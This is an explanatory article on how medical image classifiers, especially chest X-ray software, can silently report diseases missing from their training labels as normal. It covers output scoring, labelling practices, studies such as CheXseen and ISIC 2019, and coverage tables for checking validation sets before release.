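# When diagnostic AI reports an untrained disease as normal: coverage gaps, new diseases and the upkeep of validation sets

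## What a diagnostic classifier can report, and what it means for it to fail silently

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes in medical data about a patient, most often an image, and returns one or more findings from a fixed list. Hospitals use such programs on chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Developers usually build them by training a neural network on many thousands of past images paired with doctors' answers, adjusting the network until its own answers come close. They choose the list of possible findings, called the label set, before training, and the classifier cannot report a disease they left off, even if it is clearly visible in the image.

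### From the image to the word "normal"

The chest X-ray is the most common imaging test in medicine, and several companies sell software that reads it. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) describes one such product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, in detail. Its developers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults, 146,679 of them normal. It has labels for ten findings: consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), nodule, fibrosis, calcification, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung), pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and mediastinal widening (a broadened middle compartment of the chest).

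Suppose a man breaks a rib in a fall and comes in with a sore chest. His X-ray goes to the hospital's image archive and then to the software, which gives each of ten findings a score between 0 and 100. The software reports a finding only if its score is above an operating threshold, which the manufacturer recommends setting at 15. Atelectasis scores 9 and everything else scores under 5, so the software reports no findings, and a busy reader takes the film as normal. The broken rib goes unreported because fracture is not one of the ten findings and has no score of its own.

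In output of this kind, "normal" usually means only that none of the listed findings scored high enough. Radiologists mean something broader, but Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the word has no standard definition for chest X-rays, and that a normal film for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may differ from one for a healthy young patient. The listed findings also differ between products. The AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray from Siemens Healthineers, which Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, reports five findings, none of which is an enlarged heart. Two products can therefore both work as intended and still disagree about whether a film is normal when its only abnormality is an enlarged heart.

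Some models, including those that Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained for *CheXseen*, have "no disease" as a separate output. The meaning of that output depends on which diseases the people who labelled the training films were looking for.

All of these are closed-set classifiers, which must choose from their label set for any input. They rely on what Shi and colleagues call the "closed world" assumption, that no new class of case will appear after training. A model with ten chest labels will return ten scores for an X-ray of a hand unless a separate check rejects the image first.

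The forced answer can also be the wrong disease. Agarwal and colleagues show the film of a ten-year-old with a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first right rib. The software marked the area with a score of 73 and labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule, the closest findings on its list. That diagnosis is wrong, but anyone who opens the film will look at the right spot. The man with the broken rib is worse off because his result is a false normal, meaning that the model reports a patient with disease as normal or as having no finding.

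### Counting the errors

Judging whether any of these outputs is wrong requires a reference standard, which is the evidence that stands in for the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy, the later course of the illness or the agreement of several experts. Agarwal and colleagues used a radiologist with ten years' experience, who read each film with laboratory results, CT scans and the patient's history at hand. The original signed report served as a second reading, and two radiologists together settled any disagreements between the readings. By that standard, 200 of the 958 films, which were all from children, showed at least one of seven findings they had defined as relevant. At the threshold of 15, the counts were as follows.

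| | Relevant finding present | No relevant finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the film | 175 | 134 | 309 |
| Software does not flag it | 25 | 624 | 649 |
| Total | 200 | 758 | 958 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags, here 175 of 200, or 87.5%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 624 of 758, or 82.3%. The second row contains the false normals. Of the 649 films that the software did not flag, 25 had a relevant finding, about one in 26. All 25 showed a finding in the label set. Models also miss diseases they were trained to detect, so a false normal does not by itself prove that the label set is incomplete.

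Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. When Agarwal and colleagues raised it from 15 to 44.5, specificity rose to 92.4% and sensitivity fell to 80.0%. That meant roughly 76 fewer patients falsely flagged and 15 more missed.

The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-diseased one. Suppose two films with disease score 40 and 10, and three without score 30, 12 and 5. There are six ways to pair a diseased film with a healthy one. The film scoring 40 is higher than all three healthy films, and the film scoring 10 is higher than only one, so the diseased film scores higher in four of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.67. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. The product in the table had an AUC of 0.94. A model with a high AUC can still miss many patients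 if its threshold is set too high.

None of these figures can reflect a disease that the reference standard leaves out. The readers of the 958 films recorded seven types of finding, and a broken rib was not one of them. A film showing only a broken rib would therefore go in the column "no relevant finding". If the software flagged nothing on that film, the false normal would count among the 624 correct answers and slightly raise the specificity.

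Software can signal a failure by rejecting a corrupt file, printing an error message or attaching a low confidence score to its answer, and a person then takes over. A silent failure is a wrong output with no such signal. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use a narrower definition, a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, which means that both the classifier and the check on it have failed. The broken rib fits both definitions. Each of the ten scores below 10 rates the presence of one finding, so together they amount to a confident report that all ten findings are absent, even though such low scores may look like uncertainty. A healthy chest could produce the same scores.

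The display can hide even more information. The Siemens product rates its findings from 1 to 10, and the manufacturer's preset shows only those rated 6 or higher. A finding that scored 5 is left off the screen just like one that scored 1, so the user can't tell them apart.

### Two meanings of "validation"

People who build models and people who use them on patients mean different things by "validation". Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, divide the making of a model into training, tuning and testing. In tuning, developers adjust settings and pick the best version. In testing, they measure the finished model's accuracy, preferably on cases that played no part in the earlier steps. "Validation" means tuning in machine learning but testing in medicine, so a model described as "validated" may not yet have been tested on new patients.

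Regulators tend to use the medical sense. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US agency that clears medical devices, has separate chapters for model development and validation. It also acknowledges that AI developers use "validation" for data curation and model tuning, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. From here on, "validation set" has the medical sense of cases kept apart from training and tuning and used only to judge a finished model.

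Where test cases come from matters as much as keeping them separate from the training cases. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 films at one hospital, trains on 8,000, tunes on 1,000 and keeps 1,000 for testing. Kim and colleagues would not call the last 1,000 an external test set, because they come from the same hospital as the rest. If none of that hospital's patients had a particular disease, it will be missing from all three sets, so the test set cannot reveal that the training and tuning sets lack it.

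### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a disease, or a form of one, that occurs among a model's patients but is absent, unlabelled or very rare in its training data. Such gaps are ordinary because the usual datasets label only a limited number of common diseases. Labelling every possible disease on every film is difficult and expensive, as Shi and colleagues observe. What a developer can do about a gap depends on which of three kinds it is.

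An unseen disease has no images in the training data. The clearest example is a disease that did not exist when the developers finished collecting images. Researchers can also make an existing disease unseen by removing its images. Before training, Shi and colleagues removed every film showing any of six chosen diseases from a large public set of chest X-rays.

An unlabelled disease appears in the training images but has no label. For a second model, the same team kept all the films and deleted only the six labels. This also happens unintentionally. If 200 of 10,000 training films show a broken rib and nothing else, and the label set has no entry for fractures, those 200 usually go into training as negatives, along with the healthy chests. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a disease is missing from the images or only from the labels. Shi and colleagues name pneumomediastinum,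 air trapped in the middle of the chest, as a serious condition missing from the commonly used chest X-ray databases. Some films in those databases may well show it, but without a label nobody can look them up.

A hidden subclass is harder to notice because the disease is on the list. It is a form of a labelled disease that looks different from the rest and that nobody recorded separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", a single label that covers solid and subsolid tumours (the latter fainter and hazier on an image), some near the centre of the chest and some at the edge. If a validation set contains 90 solid and 10 subsolid cancers, a model that finds 88 of the solid ones and 2 of the subsolid ones has an overall sensitivity of 90%, but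 only 20% for subsolid tumours. Any overall figure mostly reflects the larger group, and the smaller one may matter more, since serious forms of disease tend to be rarer than mild ones.

Many errors have nothing to do with coverage. A different make of scanner, another hospital's exposure settings or a blurred image can make a model miss a disease that it otherwise detects well. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease whose sensitivity was 87% in validation but only 60–80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras gave poorer images than those in the validation data. The disease was on the algorithm's label set. A rough way to tell such errors from coverage gaps is to ask whether the model would have found the disease on a good image from a familiar machine. If it would, the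 problem lies with the images, and a new label will not help. The two can be hard to separate because a new hospital often brings new scanners and new kinds of patient at the same time.

### Who looks at the film after the model

How much harm a false normal does depends on whether a person still reads the film, and when.

As a second reader, the model works alongside a radiologist who reads every film anyway. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compares its findings with the radiologist's written report and flags what the report seems to have missed. As long as the radiologist has reached a verdict independently, a model that misses the broken rib leaves the report unchanged, and the patient loses only the benefit of a second look. Niehoff and colleagues suggest that the greatest use of the Siemens product may be to reassure radiologists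 who have searched a film and found nothing. For a disease outside the five listed findings, that reassurance would have no basis.

As Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a triage model moves films with signs of an urgent finding, such as a pneumothorax, up the radiologist's list, and a physician still issues every report. A false normal therefore delays the report, which may be harmless in a department that clears its list by evening. But Nash and colleagues cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom that had waited more than 30 days for a report, and a missed emergency at the back of a queue like that is found too late to be treated as an emergency.

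In the third use, the model issues the final report on films it finds normal, without human review, and radiologists read only the rest. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* presents this as a way to save reporting time when radiologists are scarce. The company Oxipit already holds a European CE mark for a product that does it. In the United Kingdom, as of April 2026, the rules on medical radiation still prohibited the practice because they required a person to sign each report.

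This is the use in which a false normal can reach the patient unchecked. Developers guard against it by setting the threshold very low, and Nash and colleagues cite sensitivities above 99% with specificities between 28% and 67%. At 28%, the software would clear 28 of every 100 healthy patients and send the other 72 to a radiologist. But those sensitivities cover only the diseases that the reference standard counted. Lowering the threshold does little to catch a disease that barely changes any of the scores. The usual audit is also impossible, because the cleared films have no radiologist's report to compare with the model's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of those films instead.

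For every X-ray outside that sample, the doctor who requested it is the last person who can question the result. In the workflow Nash and colleagues propose, that doctor can still ask a radiologist to look at the X-ray. They give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray.

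## How a disease missing from training becomes a normal result

Developers mostly use one of two formulas for the last step of a diagnostic classifier, which turns raw numbers into the scores that a hospital sees. An unlisted disease can come out as normal under either formula, though for different reasons.

### Scores that must sum to 1

For every item on its label set, a neural network first computes a raw number called a logit. It can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means stronger support for that item. Developers who want a single answer per image usually convert the logits with a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

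score of class k = e^(logit of k) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

Suppose a model with three classes (normal, pneumonia and pleural effusion) receives the X-ray of the man with the broken rib. The logits are 2.0 for normal, 0.5 for pneumonia and −0.5 for effusion. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to 9.64. Dividing each by that total gives scores of 77%, 17% and 6%, so the screen shows "normal, 77%".

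Those scores add up to 100%, leaving none for "something else". The 77% only compares the three listed answers. The comparison is correct, because this film does look more like a healthy chest than like pneumonia or an effusion, but the score is not the probability that the man is healthy.

Softmax also hides how strongly the network responded. Subtracting 5 from every logit in the example gives −3.0, −4.5 and −5.5, but the scores are still 77%, 17% and 6% because only the differences between logits count. A film with low logits for every class can therefore get the same scores as a textbook healthy chest.

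A fourth class called "other" could cover some diseases outside the other three. But developers need images to train it, and they can't collect images of a disease that nobody has encountered yet.

### A separate score for each finding

A patient can have several findings at once, so many chest X-ray models score each one separately. The usual formula is the sigmoid, which uses one logit at a time:

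score of a finding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

Suppose the man's film now goes to a model that scores pneumonia, effusion and pneumothorax. The logits are −3.0, −2.5 and −3.5, which give scores of 5%, 8% and 3%. These add up to 16%, but they don't have to add up to any particular total. Each score is below the operating threshold of 15%, so the report reads "no finding".

Unlike softmax, this formula allows for "none of these". The error comes from reporting "none of these" as "normal". If the three findings occur independently, the chance that all three are absent is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 85%. That figure covers only those three diseases and gives no information about the ribs.

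A network also tends to give low scores when it lacks evidence. During training, a formula called the loss penalises scores that differ from the labels. If 5% of the training films show an effusion, a network that could learn nothing from the films would minimise its average penalty by scoring every film 5% for effusion. An image without usable evidence for any listed finding therefore tends to get much the same low scores as a healthy chest.

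### What training keeps and what it can discard

The network first reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. It then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training adjusts the features and weights together until the logits distinguish the listed classes. It keeps a feature that responds to white patches in the lung because that feature helps separate pneumonia from a healthy chest, but it may discard one that follows the outline of a rib, which doesn't help with that task. Two films that differ only in a broken rib can then end up with almost the same features, and no later calculation on those features can tell the films apart.

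Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed this with ordinary photographs. They trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, since a network can tell a cat from a truck without learning how cats differ from dogs. A standard measure of distance from the training images separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

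The same team tested larger networks trained on a thousand categories of photograph. They fitted a simple classifier to the networks' features using both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real safety check wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier couldn't separate the two cleanly on the harder image sets, and a better scoring rule can't help where the features have lost the information needed to tell them apart.

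A high score also isn't evidence that the training data included similar images. In the softmax example, if the constants are zero and another film produces the same features at twice the strength, the logits double to 4.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and the score for "normal" rises from 77% to 95%. Those features could be stronger than on any film in the training data, in which case a film less like the training data would get a higher score.

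Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that the top softmax score tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on correctly classified ones, but that it corresponds poorly to real confidence. Many unfamiliar images can therefore still score high enough to be accepted. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) describes a network that sorts medical images by type and had not been trained on chest X-rays. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar images, a low top score flagged only 65.8% of the chest X-rays. The network assigned the other third to a wrong type with scores high enough to pass.

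### Labels that teach the error

Training data can also directly teach a network to score a disease as absent. Most large chest X-ray datasets take their labels from written reports, and a finding is usually labelled negative unless the report yields a positive label for it.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in full. The challenge was a public competition in reading chest X-rays. Its 142,928 training films came from PadChest, a Spanish collection whose creators had extracted labels from the reports. A radiologist matched the PadChest labels to the competition's 30 categories and left those without a clear equivalent unmatched. Each film received a list of 30 numbers, with a 1 for each category that matched one of its labels and a 0 for the rest. A film whose only abnormality was outside the 30 categories therefore went into training with 30 zeros.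 Dong and colleagues warn that such films "should not be interpreted as confirmed normal studies".

The network trains on the labels without the paper's warning, and each zero pushes a score down. How much harm this does depends on whether the developer trains on "Normal", which is one of the 30 categories. A healthy film has a 1 in that category, while the film with the off-list disease has a 0, so training on all 30 preserves the difference between them. If the developer drops "Normal" and trains on the findings alone, both films have exactly the same targets, and the network learns to score the film with the off-list disease as it would a healthy chest.

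A label that suggests the patient is healthy makes the problem worse. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 edition of the competition, which used another large collection, MIMIC-CXR. The collection's 14 original labels included "No Finding", which meant that none of the abnormalities on the list was present. When the organisers extended the list to 26, a film marked "No Finding" under the old scheme could show any of the 12 additions. They replaced the label with "Normal", for films whose report mentioned no cardiopulmonary disease or abnormality. Longer lists help only to a limited extent. The 2024 edition had 45 labels, whereas Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings.

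*Classification of Chest XRay Diseases through image processing and analysis techniques* (2026) still misreads the "No Finding" label in CheXpert, a public set of 224,316 chest X-rays, as meaning that the patient is healthy. It makes "No Finding" one of five classes, alongside enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Anyone using the resulting model would have good reason to read that class as a healthy chest.

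Even the share of normal films in a dataset depends on who labels them and whether they work from the written reports or the images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* gives figures from 2026 for one set of films that several people labelled separately. Two annotators working from the reports marked 2.5% and 3.1% of the films "No Finding", while two others working from the images marked 14.0% and 19.8%. Networks trained on these labels would learn quite different definitions of normal from the same films.

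### CheXseen: hiding six diseases from a network

*CheXseen* (2021) is the most direct test of what happens when a disease is missing from training. A Stanford University team split nine diseases in the CheXpert chest X-rays into "seen" and "unseen" groups. The three seen diseases were consolidation, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. The six unseen ones were pneumothorax, fracture, atelectasis, oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), lung lesions, and a category for other disorders of the lung's lining.

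Shi and colleagues then trained four models of the same design. The All Diseases model was trained on every film and every label. The Any Disease model was trained on every film but learned only whether a disease was present. The Subset-Unlabeled model lacked only the six labels, and the Subset-Unseen model also lacked the films showing those diseases. The test set contained 500 studies, and the reference standard was the majority vote of several radiologists.

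The main task was to distinguish films with any disease from films with none. The table groups the AUCs by what the diseased films showed.

| Model | Only unseen diseases | Only seen diseases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Diseases | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Any Disease | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Subset-Unlabeled | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Subset-Unseen | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

When a film showed both seen and unseen diseases, all four models performed almost perfectly, presumably because the seen disease was enough to make the film look abnormal. On films with only unseen diseases, the model trained without any examples of them did worst, scoring 0.937, compared with 0.957 for the model trained on the same diseases without their labels. Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to misclassify unseen diseases as "no disease", and that this mistake is likely when such a disease appears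 alone.

The drop is statistically significant but modest, and "tend to" is too strong a claim to base on an AUC. How often a model reports such films as disease-free depends on the operating threshold, and the paper gives no false-normal rate at any threshold.

If the scores of healthy and diseased films followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.937 would mean missing about 9% of the diseased films at a specificity of 80%, and about 30% at a specificity of 95%. For an AUC of 0.957, the figures would be about 6% and 22%. These estimates are rough because real scores may not follow such curves. Developers also usually set the threshold using diseases the model was trained on, and if unseen diseases score lower as a group, more of them will fall below it.

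Researchers can report the share of all abnormalities that a system misses at the threshold in use. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which deals with tissue samples from drug-safety studies, gets this share by counting every abnormal sample as positive, whether or not its type was in the training data, and only healthy tissue as negative.

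*CheXseen* also reports inconsistent figures. In its AUC table, the Subset-Unseen model scores 0.020 below the All Diseases model on films with only unseen diseases, but its separate table of differences lists the gap as 0.035. The text reports a gap of 0.028 between the Subset-Unseen and Subset-Unlabeled models, while the AUC table again gives 0.020. The difference table lists the Subset-Unlabeled model as 0.007 below All Diseases, and 0.035 minus 0.007 is 0.028, so the two larger gaps are consistent with each other but not with the AUCs. All versions show a drop, but its size is uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

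The experiment may also understate the risk of leaving a disease unlabelled. The team deleted six disease labels but kept the "no disease" label, so a film showing only a pneumothorax was presumably still marked as not disease-free. The Subset-Unlabeled model could therefore learn that something was wrong with the film, which would explain why it matched the All Diseases model at 0.957. In an ordinary dataset, films showing a disease that nobody recorded may be wrongly labelled "normal", in which case the model would not have this indirect help.

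The average AUC for detecting the three seen diseases rose from 0.851 with all ten labels to 0.888 with the six labels deleted. Shi and colleagues suspect that learning many diseases at once interferes with learning each one. Whatever the reason, a developer who tested only the listed diseases would have seen the shorter list as an improvement.

The last part of the study tests a detector for unseen diseases. The team ran the models on a separate set of 200 labelled studies and used the models' internal outputs to train a simple classifier to detect whether a film showed any of the six diseases. The average AUC was 0.873 with the features just before the final scores and 0.860 with the final scores themselves. The classifier learned from labelled examples of the diseases it was meant to find, so a hospital could build one after collecting some cases, but not for a disease that has not yet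 appeared.

The model trained without the six diseases still kept much of the useful information about them. Its features gave an AUC of 0.870, almost the same as the 0.875 from the model trained on all of them. This may not hold for other diseases, because these six are common chest findings that share many visual signs with the three used in training, and the films all came from one source. Shi and colleagues list the small number of diseases and the lack of outside test data as limitations.

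### A newer experiment on the liver

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to replicate *CheXseen* directly. The closest recent experiment is by Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*. They took 15,609 liver CT scans covering six common diseases and, for each disease, trained a model only on the scans that didn't show it. Their models are a newer kind that matches images with text, so a user can ask for a disease by name even if the model never trained on it.

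Asking about a disease by name helped little. One of these models, Disease-VL, found 65% of cases on average when it had trained on all the diseases, using a threshold that left 95% of scans without the disease unflagged. When a disease was missing from training, the model found between 0% and 17% of its cases, depending on the disease. These detection rates at a threshold, which *CheXseen* does not report, look far worse than a drop of 0.02 in AUC.

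These results don't measure false normals, though. The scans without the missing disease included scans with other liver diseases, so some of the failures were confusions between diseases. A second experiment comes closer. Hou and colleagues took models trained on all six diseases, tested them on two rare diseases outside the list, and compared those scans only with scans showing no liver lesion. The four models that work from disease names reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83 for abscess, a pocket of pus, but only 0.47 to 0.66 for hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer. Even here, each score measures only how well a model detected the named disease. A model that gave hepatoblastoma a low score might have given another cancer a high one, and so still flagged the scan as abnormal.

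### Two systems that raised the wrong alarm

In some older studies, AI assigned an untrained disease to a category other than "normal". In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a contest for programs that classify close-up photographs of skin lesions. Entrants received 25,331 training images of eight kinds of lesion, from ordinary moles to melanoma. The test images also included other kinds of lesion, which belonged in a ninth category, "None of the others". Entrants received no training images for that category, and there was no category for healthy skin.

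Sixty-four teams entered the competition. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) compared the programs with 18 dermatologists on part of the test set. The dermatologists correctly assigned 26% of the lesions of types missing from training to the ninth category, and the programs 6%. On the full test set, the 25 best programs averaged 11%, the same as choosing at random among nine answers. The overall winner recognised 1.6%, although its team had collected extra images of warts, cysts and healthy skin to help it identify this category.

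The programs mostly raised false alarms. The 25 best called 47.1% of the untrained lesions malignant, including 32.4% that they called basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. They called only 7.8% ordinary moles, perhaps the most reassuring answer available. Combalia and colleagues attribute much of this to colour, because most of the untrained lesions were pink, as basal cell carcinomas are. The programs called scars basal cell carcinoma 44% of the time and called harmless variations in skin colour melanoma 31% of the time.

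Most of the untrained lesions were benign, so the likely harm was unnecessary biopsies, but that depended on which diseases the organisers had left out. The same programs gave roughly a quarter of the untrained lesions one of the benign labels (mole, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma or vascular lesion). If the missing disease had been a rare cancer, patients given those labels would have been sent home with the cancer undiagnosed.

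The other case, from *Voxelwise atlas rating for computer assisted diagnosis* (Zuluaga, Burgos and colleagues, 2015), is a heart-scan program that does not use a neural network. It compares a patient's MRI scan with 60 reference scans. Twenty show normal hearts, and the other 40 come from patients born with the two great arteries swapped, 20 for each of two corrective operations. At each point in the image, the program picks the seven most similar reference scans and assigns the point to a group if at least five of the seven belong to it. The group with the most points becomes the diagnosis.

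The program's accuracy was as high as 97.3% on the conditions it had references for. Zuluaga and colleagues then gave it scans of four patients with tetralogy of Fallot, a different heart defect. It wrongly classified all four as having had the arterial switch operation, but it did flag them all as abnormal. The three groups also received nearly equal numbers of points, which could have served as a warning.

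Zuluaga and colleagues acknowledge that four patients are very few. Two of the program's three possible answers were abnormal, so random answers would have flagged all four patients about one time in five. The result shows that an unlisted disease can come out as abnormal, but not how often this happens.

### What decides where an untrained disease ends up

How a model reports an untrained disease depends first on which answers it can give. The skin programs had no "normal" answer, so they gave nearly every untrained lesion the name of some other lesion. At the opposite extreme, a chest X-ray model with separate scores reports "no finding" unless the disease pushes at least one score over the threshold.

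Whether a model flags a disease it wasn't trained on depends mostly on what the disease looks like. A scar shares its colour with basal cell carcinoma, and the ten-year-old's rib tumour resembled findings on the software's list. In the liver study, Hou and colleagues also built a model that learns 40 visual findings, such as low density or a bright rim, and recognises a disease as a combination of them. On hepatoblastoma it reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 at best for the models trained on disease names. Its training had not included hepatoblastoma, but it had learned most of the cancer's visual signs from other diseases.

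The size of a lesion also matters. *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* (2026) points out that normal anatomy dominates medical images and overwhelms subtle lesions. A hairline fracture changes a tiny part of a chest X-ray, and the rest looks like a healthy person's. If the fracture barely changes the features the model extracts, "normal" is the closest match.

The number of training examples in each class can also affect the result. In the heart study, accuracy was 91.3% when every group had ten reference scans. It fell to 10.0% when the correct group had ten and the other two had 15 each, because most of the points went to the larger groups. The program was tested on tetralogy of Fallot with equal groups. With many more normal hearts among the references, it might well have classified the four patients as normal. Neural networks don't vote in this way, but softmax models also learn how common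 each class is, and medical training sets often contain more healthy patients than patients with any one disease.

Labels matter most when the training images already include the disease. If those images are labelled negative for every finding and nothing else marks them as abnormal, the network learns to give the disease low scores, even if it looks striking. Better features won't help, because a network that can recognise the disease can also learn more reliably to classify it as normal.

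Finally, the patient may also have a disease the model was trained to detect. A fracture beside a large pleural effusion won't produce a normal report, because effusion is in the label set, and someone will probably look at the film. They may still miss the fracture. For a model with separate scores, the diseases most likely to be reported as normal are therefore those that are faint, look like nothing in the label set and occur in patients who are otherwise well, such as the man with the broken rib.

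## Finding the gaps before release

A developer can look for such diseases before any hospital uses the model. The developer can list the diseases the intended patients have, search each one for forms that the model misses, and test how the model classifies a disease that was not in its training data.

### A table of expected diseases

The list is a coverage table, with one row for each disease the intended patients are likely to have. The example below is for an imaginary chest X-ray model and a hospital that takes 50,000 chest films a year. All the numbers are made up.

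| Disease | Films a year | Harm of a miss | Training positives | Validation positives | What labelling did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 1,400 | Moderate | 9,000 | 210 | Gave it a label |
| Rib fracture | 400 | Usually minor | 200 | 6 | Marked it negative for every finding |
| Pneumothorax, not yet treated | 60 | Severe | Unknown | Unknown | Merged it with treated pneumothorax |
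| Tuberculosis | 30 | Severe, and it spreads | 0 | 0 | Had no films to label |

This developer has plenty of films showing effusions to train and test on. Rib fractures are in the data but unlabelled, so adding a label would turn 200 misleading negatives into useful examples. Relabelling can't help with tuberculosis, because there are no films of it. The developer must collect some or tell hospitals that the model does not cover the disease. The number of pneumothorax patients who had already had treatment is unknown rather than zero, because nobody recorded it, so someone has to look at the films and count.

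The developer ranks the gaps by both how common each disease is and how much harm a missed case can do. Ranking by frequency alone would put rib fractures before tuberculosis, although a patient with missed tuberculosis can die of it and infect others.

The quickest source of diseases to list is the hospital's coding data, the standard diagnosis codes that staff assign for billing and statistics. Counting the codes of everyone who had a chest X-ray gives a rough yearly frequency for hundreds of diseases. But the codes describe the patient, not the film, so a patient coded for tuberculosis may have it in the spine rather than the lungs. A text search of old radiology reports gets closer to what the films show. The search has to exclude negative findings such as "no fracture", and it will undercount minor findings, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect radiologists often leave out of their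 reports. Specialists can add diseases that are too dangerous to ignore but too rare to appear in a year or two of records, though a chest physician and an emergency doctor will probably name different ones.

A disease needs a row only if the image can show it. In *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020) drew up a list of findings for testing a Google model. They dropped emphysema, a lung disease that X-rays detect poorly, and added acute fractures. They also merged consolidation, atelectasis and fibrosis into a single category of lung opacity because the three are hard to tell apart on an X-ray.

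Even a careful list of findings leaves a lot out. For the Google team, radiologists then read 7,747 films chosen at random from hospitals in five Indian cities. Of the 1,845 abnormal films, 377 (20%) were labelled "other", either because the finding was not among the 11 on the list or because the radiologists agreed that something was wrong but not on what it was.

The people who write a coverage table also can't list a disease they haven't thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a new disease, or a new treatment that looks unfamiliar on the image, can make any such list out of date. With a row for "other", the developer can at least see how much the list leaves out today.

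### Forms that an average hides

The table can show high sensitivity for a disease even when the model misses most cases of a rare form of it. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 patients with the disease, 990 with the usual form and 10 with a rare one. If the model detects 95% of the usual cases and 10% of the rare ones, its overall sensitivity is 94.2%, less than one percentage point below its sensitivity for the usual form.

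Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subclasses like this one. All three need extra labels only on the test cases, and adding those takes much less work than relabelling a training set.

In schema completion, an expert lists the forms of a disease in advance and labels every test case accordingly. In a test of a model that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays with an AUC of 0.994, a radiologist recorded the site and appearance of 643 fractures. The model detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of those the radiologist considered subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by these percentages, about 7 of the 12 misses.

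In error auditing, an expert reviews the model's mistakes and looks for what they have in common. One audit examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A radiologist then sorted every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without one and 0.87 overall. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. About 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already being treated, and the model did worse on untreated patients, who were still in danger.

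An audit depends on the auditor noticing patterns in the errors, but a form of a disease with only three cases in the test set may produce too few errors to show one.

Clustering automates part of the search. The team used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort all the test cases of one disease into two to five groups according to the network's features. They then looked for two large groups, one with many errors and one with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the films in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. Anyone who opened a few films from each group would probably have spotted the difference.

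The same method failed on a set of limb X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.98 for films showing metal hardware, such as plates and screws, and 0.76 for films showing worn joints, but the algorithm's two clusters contained similar shares of each. Training may have discarded the features that distinguish such films. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes this weakness of clustering.

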